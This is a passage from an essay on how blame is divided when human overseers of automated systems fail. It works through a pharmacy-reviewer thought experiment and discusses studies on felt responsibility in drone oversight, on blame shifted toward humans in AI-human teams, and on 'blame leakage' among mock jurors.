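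Treating blame as a fixed sum is especially harmful when many people are involved. In a 1996 article that Elish discusses, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands, using the Therac-25 as an example. If 40 people worked on a system and divided the blame equally, each would get 2.5%, which seems negligible. If we judge each person by their own conduct instead, the executive who ignored a report of an overdose deserves the same blame however large the company is.

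That does not help when each person made only a small, understandable mistake, as the four uninformed employees did in the earlier version of the pharmacy. Blaming each of them severely would be unfair, but blaming nobody may seem inadequate after a death. One answer is to blame the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes two objections, that groups cannot be moral agents in the way their members can, and that collective blame is unfair to individuals. A less controversial answer is to blame anyone who could have arranged for the facts to be put together but failed to, such as directors who never asked anyone to compare staffing with error rates. If there was no such person, the company might still owe the family money and an apology without anyone deserving severe blame.

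### Four reviewers

Four versions of the pharmacy case help to separate the overseer's conduct from the design of the role. The role is either workable, with five minutes for each prescription, a warning about the notes, and regular tests, or unworkable, with 32 seconds for each, no warning, and notes hidden behind a tab. In each role, the reviewer is either diligent and tries to do the job, or distracted and watches football while approving nearly everything unread.

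| Reviewer and role | Blame for the reviewer | Blame for the managers | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent, workable | Little or none for a single slip | Little or none | Whether a momentary slip is ever blameworthy |
| Distracted, workable | Serious | Little, unless they tolerated a known habit | Whether a reviewer who never thought about the danger is culpable |
| Diligent, unworkable | None for the miss; perhaps some for staying silent | Serious | Whether the company deserves blame as well as its managers |
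| Distracted, unworkable | Serious for not trying | Serious | Whether each is to blame for the injury or only for taking the risk |

The rival views agree that a reviewer who does everything possible in an unworkable role is not to blame for the miss. They also agree that managers who knowingly created that role are to blame, as is a reviewer who knows the danger and watches football anyway. They disagree about individuals mainly when someone had a fair chance to notice a danger but did not think of it.

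The distracted reviewer in the unworkable role is the hardest case because each side can point to the other. Some invented numbers help. Suppose the pharmacy receives 100 dangerous prescriptions. A diligent reviewer misses 10 of them in the workable role and 50 in the unworkable one. A distracted reviewer misses 95 in either. Suppose too that the harder errors are the same for everyone, so that anyone who catches a hard one would also catch the easier ones. The 95 misses then divide as follows:

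| What would have caught the error | Number of misses |
|---|---|
| The reviewer paying attention, even in the bad role | 95 − 50 = 45 |
| Only attention and a better role together | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Neither | 10 |

For 40 of the 95 errors, the reviewer can truthfully say that paying attention would have made no difference because the role was unworkable, and the managers that a better role would have made no difference because the reviewer was not looking. If both excuses succeeded, nobody would be to blame for errors that would have been caught if the reviewer and the managers had done their jobs. It is much more sensible to reject both excuses, because each party took an unjustified risk with patients' safety and neither should benefit from the other's failure.

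The reviewer could have prevented the other 45 errors just by paying attention. Improving the role would not have helped while the reviewer was watching football. The managers would still deserve blame for designing a check that misses half of all dangerous errors even when the reviewer tries, but the reviewer is more to blame for the injuries.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Experiments on whom people blame cannot settle who deserves it. Most people might, for example, blame the person nearest the failure because that person is easiest to picture. The results can still help predict what jurors, journalists and overseers themselves are likely to think.

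In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible overseers feel when software restricts their options. They analysed results from 274 people who each watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. When the drone got into difficulty in each video, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. The screen displayed six actions. Some participants could choose any of the six, while for others an AI system had disabled all but four, two or one. The correct action was always available in the first nine videos. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one failure.

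Participants then rated responsibility on a seven-point scale. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the groups differed significantly overall (p < 0.001). Ratings did not differ significantly between participants with two options and those with six. Participants with less choice felt less responsible themselves but did not hold the developer more responsible, which is another sign that people do not always treat responsibility as a fixed sum.

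The experiment is better evidence about how responsible people feel in a job than about who deserves blame. Participants with a choice may have misjudged their responsibility, since nobody could have prevented the last crash, however many options they had. They had also made more mistakes than the others in the earlier rounds, so some of them may have felt responsible for those. The drone was not real, most participants presumably had little experience of such work, and nobody asked them about the organisation that had put them in charge.

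An organisation could make overseers feel responsible by giving them a second button that does nothing useful, a pseudo-choice that Faas and colleagues warn against. Participants in their study could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting everything could not save the drone. The pharmacy reviewer's power to refuse a prescription may also be a pseudo-choice when the reviewer has no time to read the notes.

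In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported that people blamed drivers more than automated cars when both made mistakes. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a person and an AI system shared moral responsibility for an outcome, people shifted responsibility towards the person, even when they were that person themselves. This finding is compatible with the drone experiment, which made a different comparison. People may hold a human more responsible than an AI teammate and still feel less responsible when the software leaves them no choice.

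Those findings concern blame between a person and a machine, but a court has to choose among people and companies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) therefore compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign some of it to the AI system and when they cannot. It uses the term "blame leakage" and relates the idea to Elish's crumple zone. Suppose a juror would assign 40% of the fault to a pharmacy's AI system, 40% to the pharmacy and 20% to the reviewer. If the court does not allow fault to be assigned to the AI system and the juror keeps the other shares in proportion, the pharmacy gets about 67% and the reviewer about 33%. If the juror instead moves the AI system's whole share to the reviewer, as the nearest person, the reviewer's share triples to 60%, although the reviewer's conduct is the same.

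The study also reviews earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. People can evidently distinguish who is to blame from who should pay.
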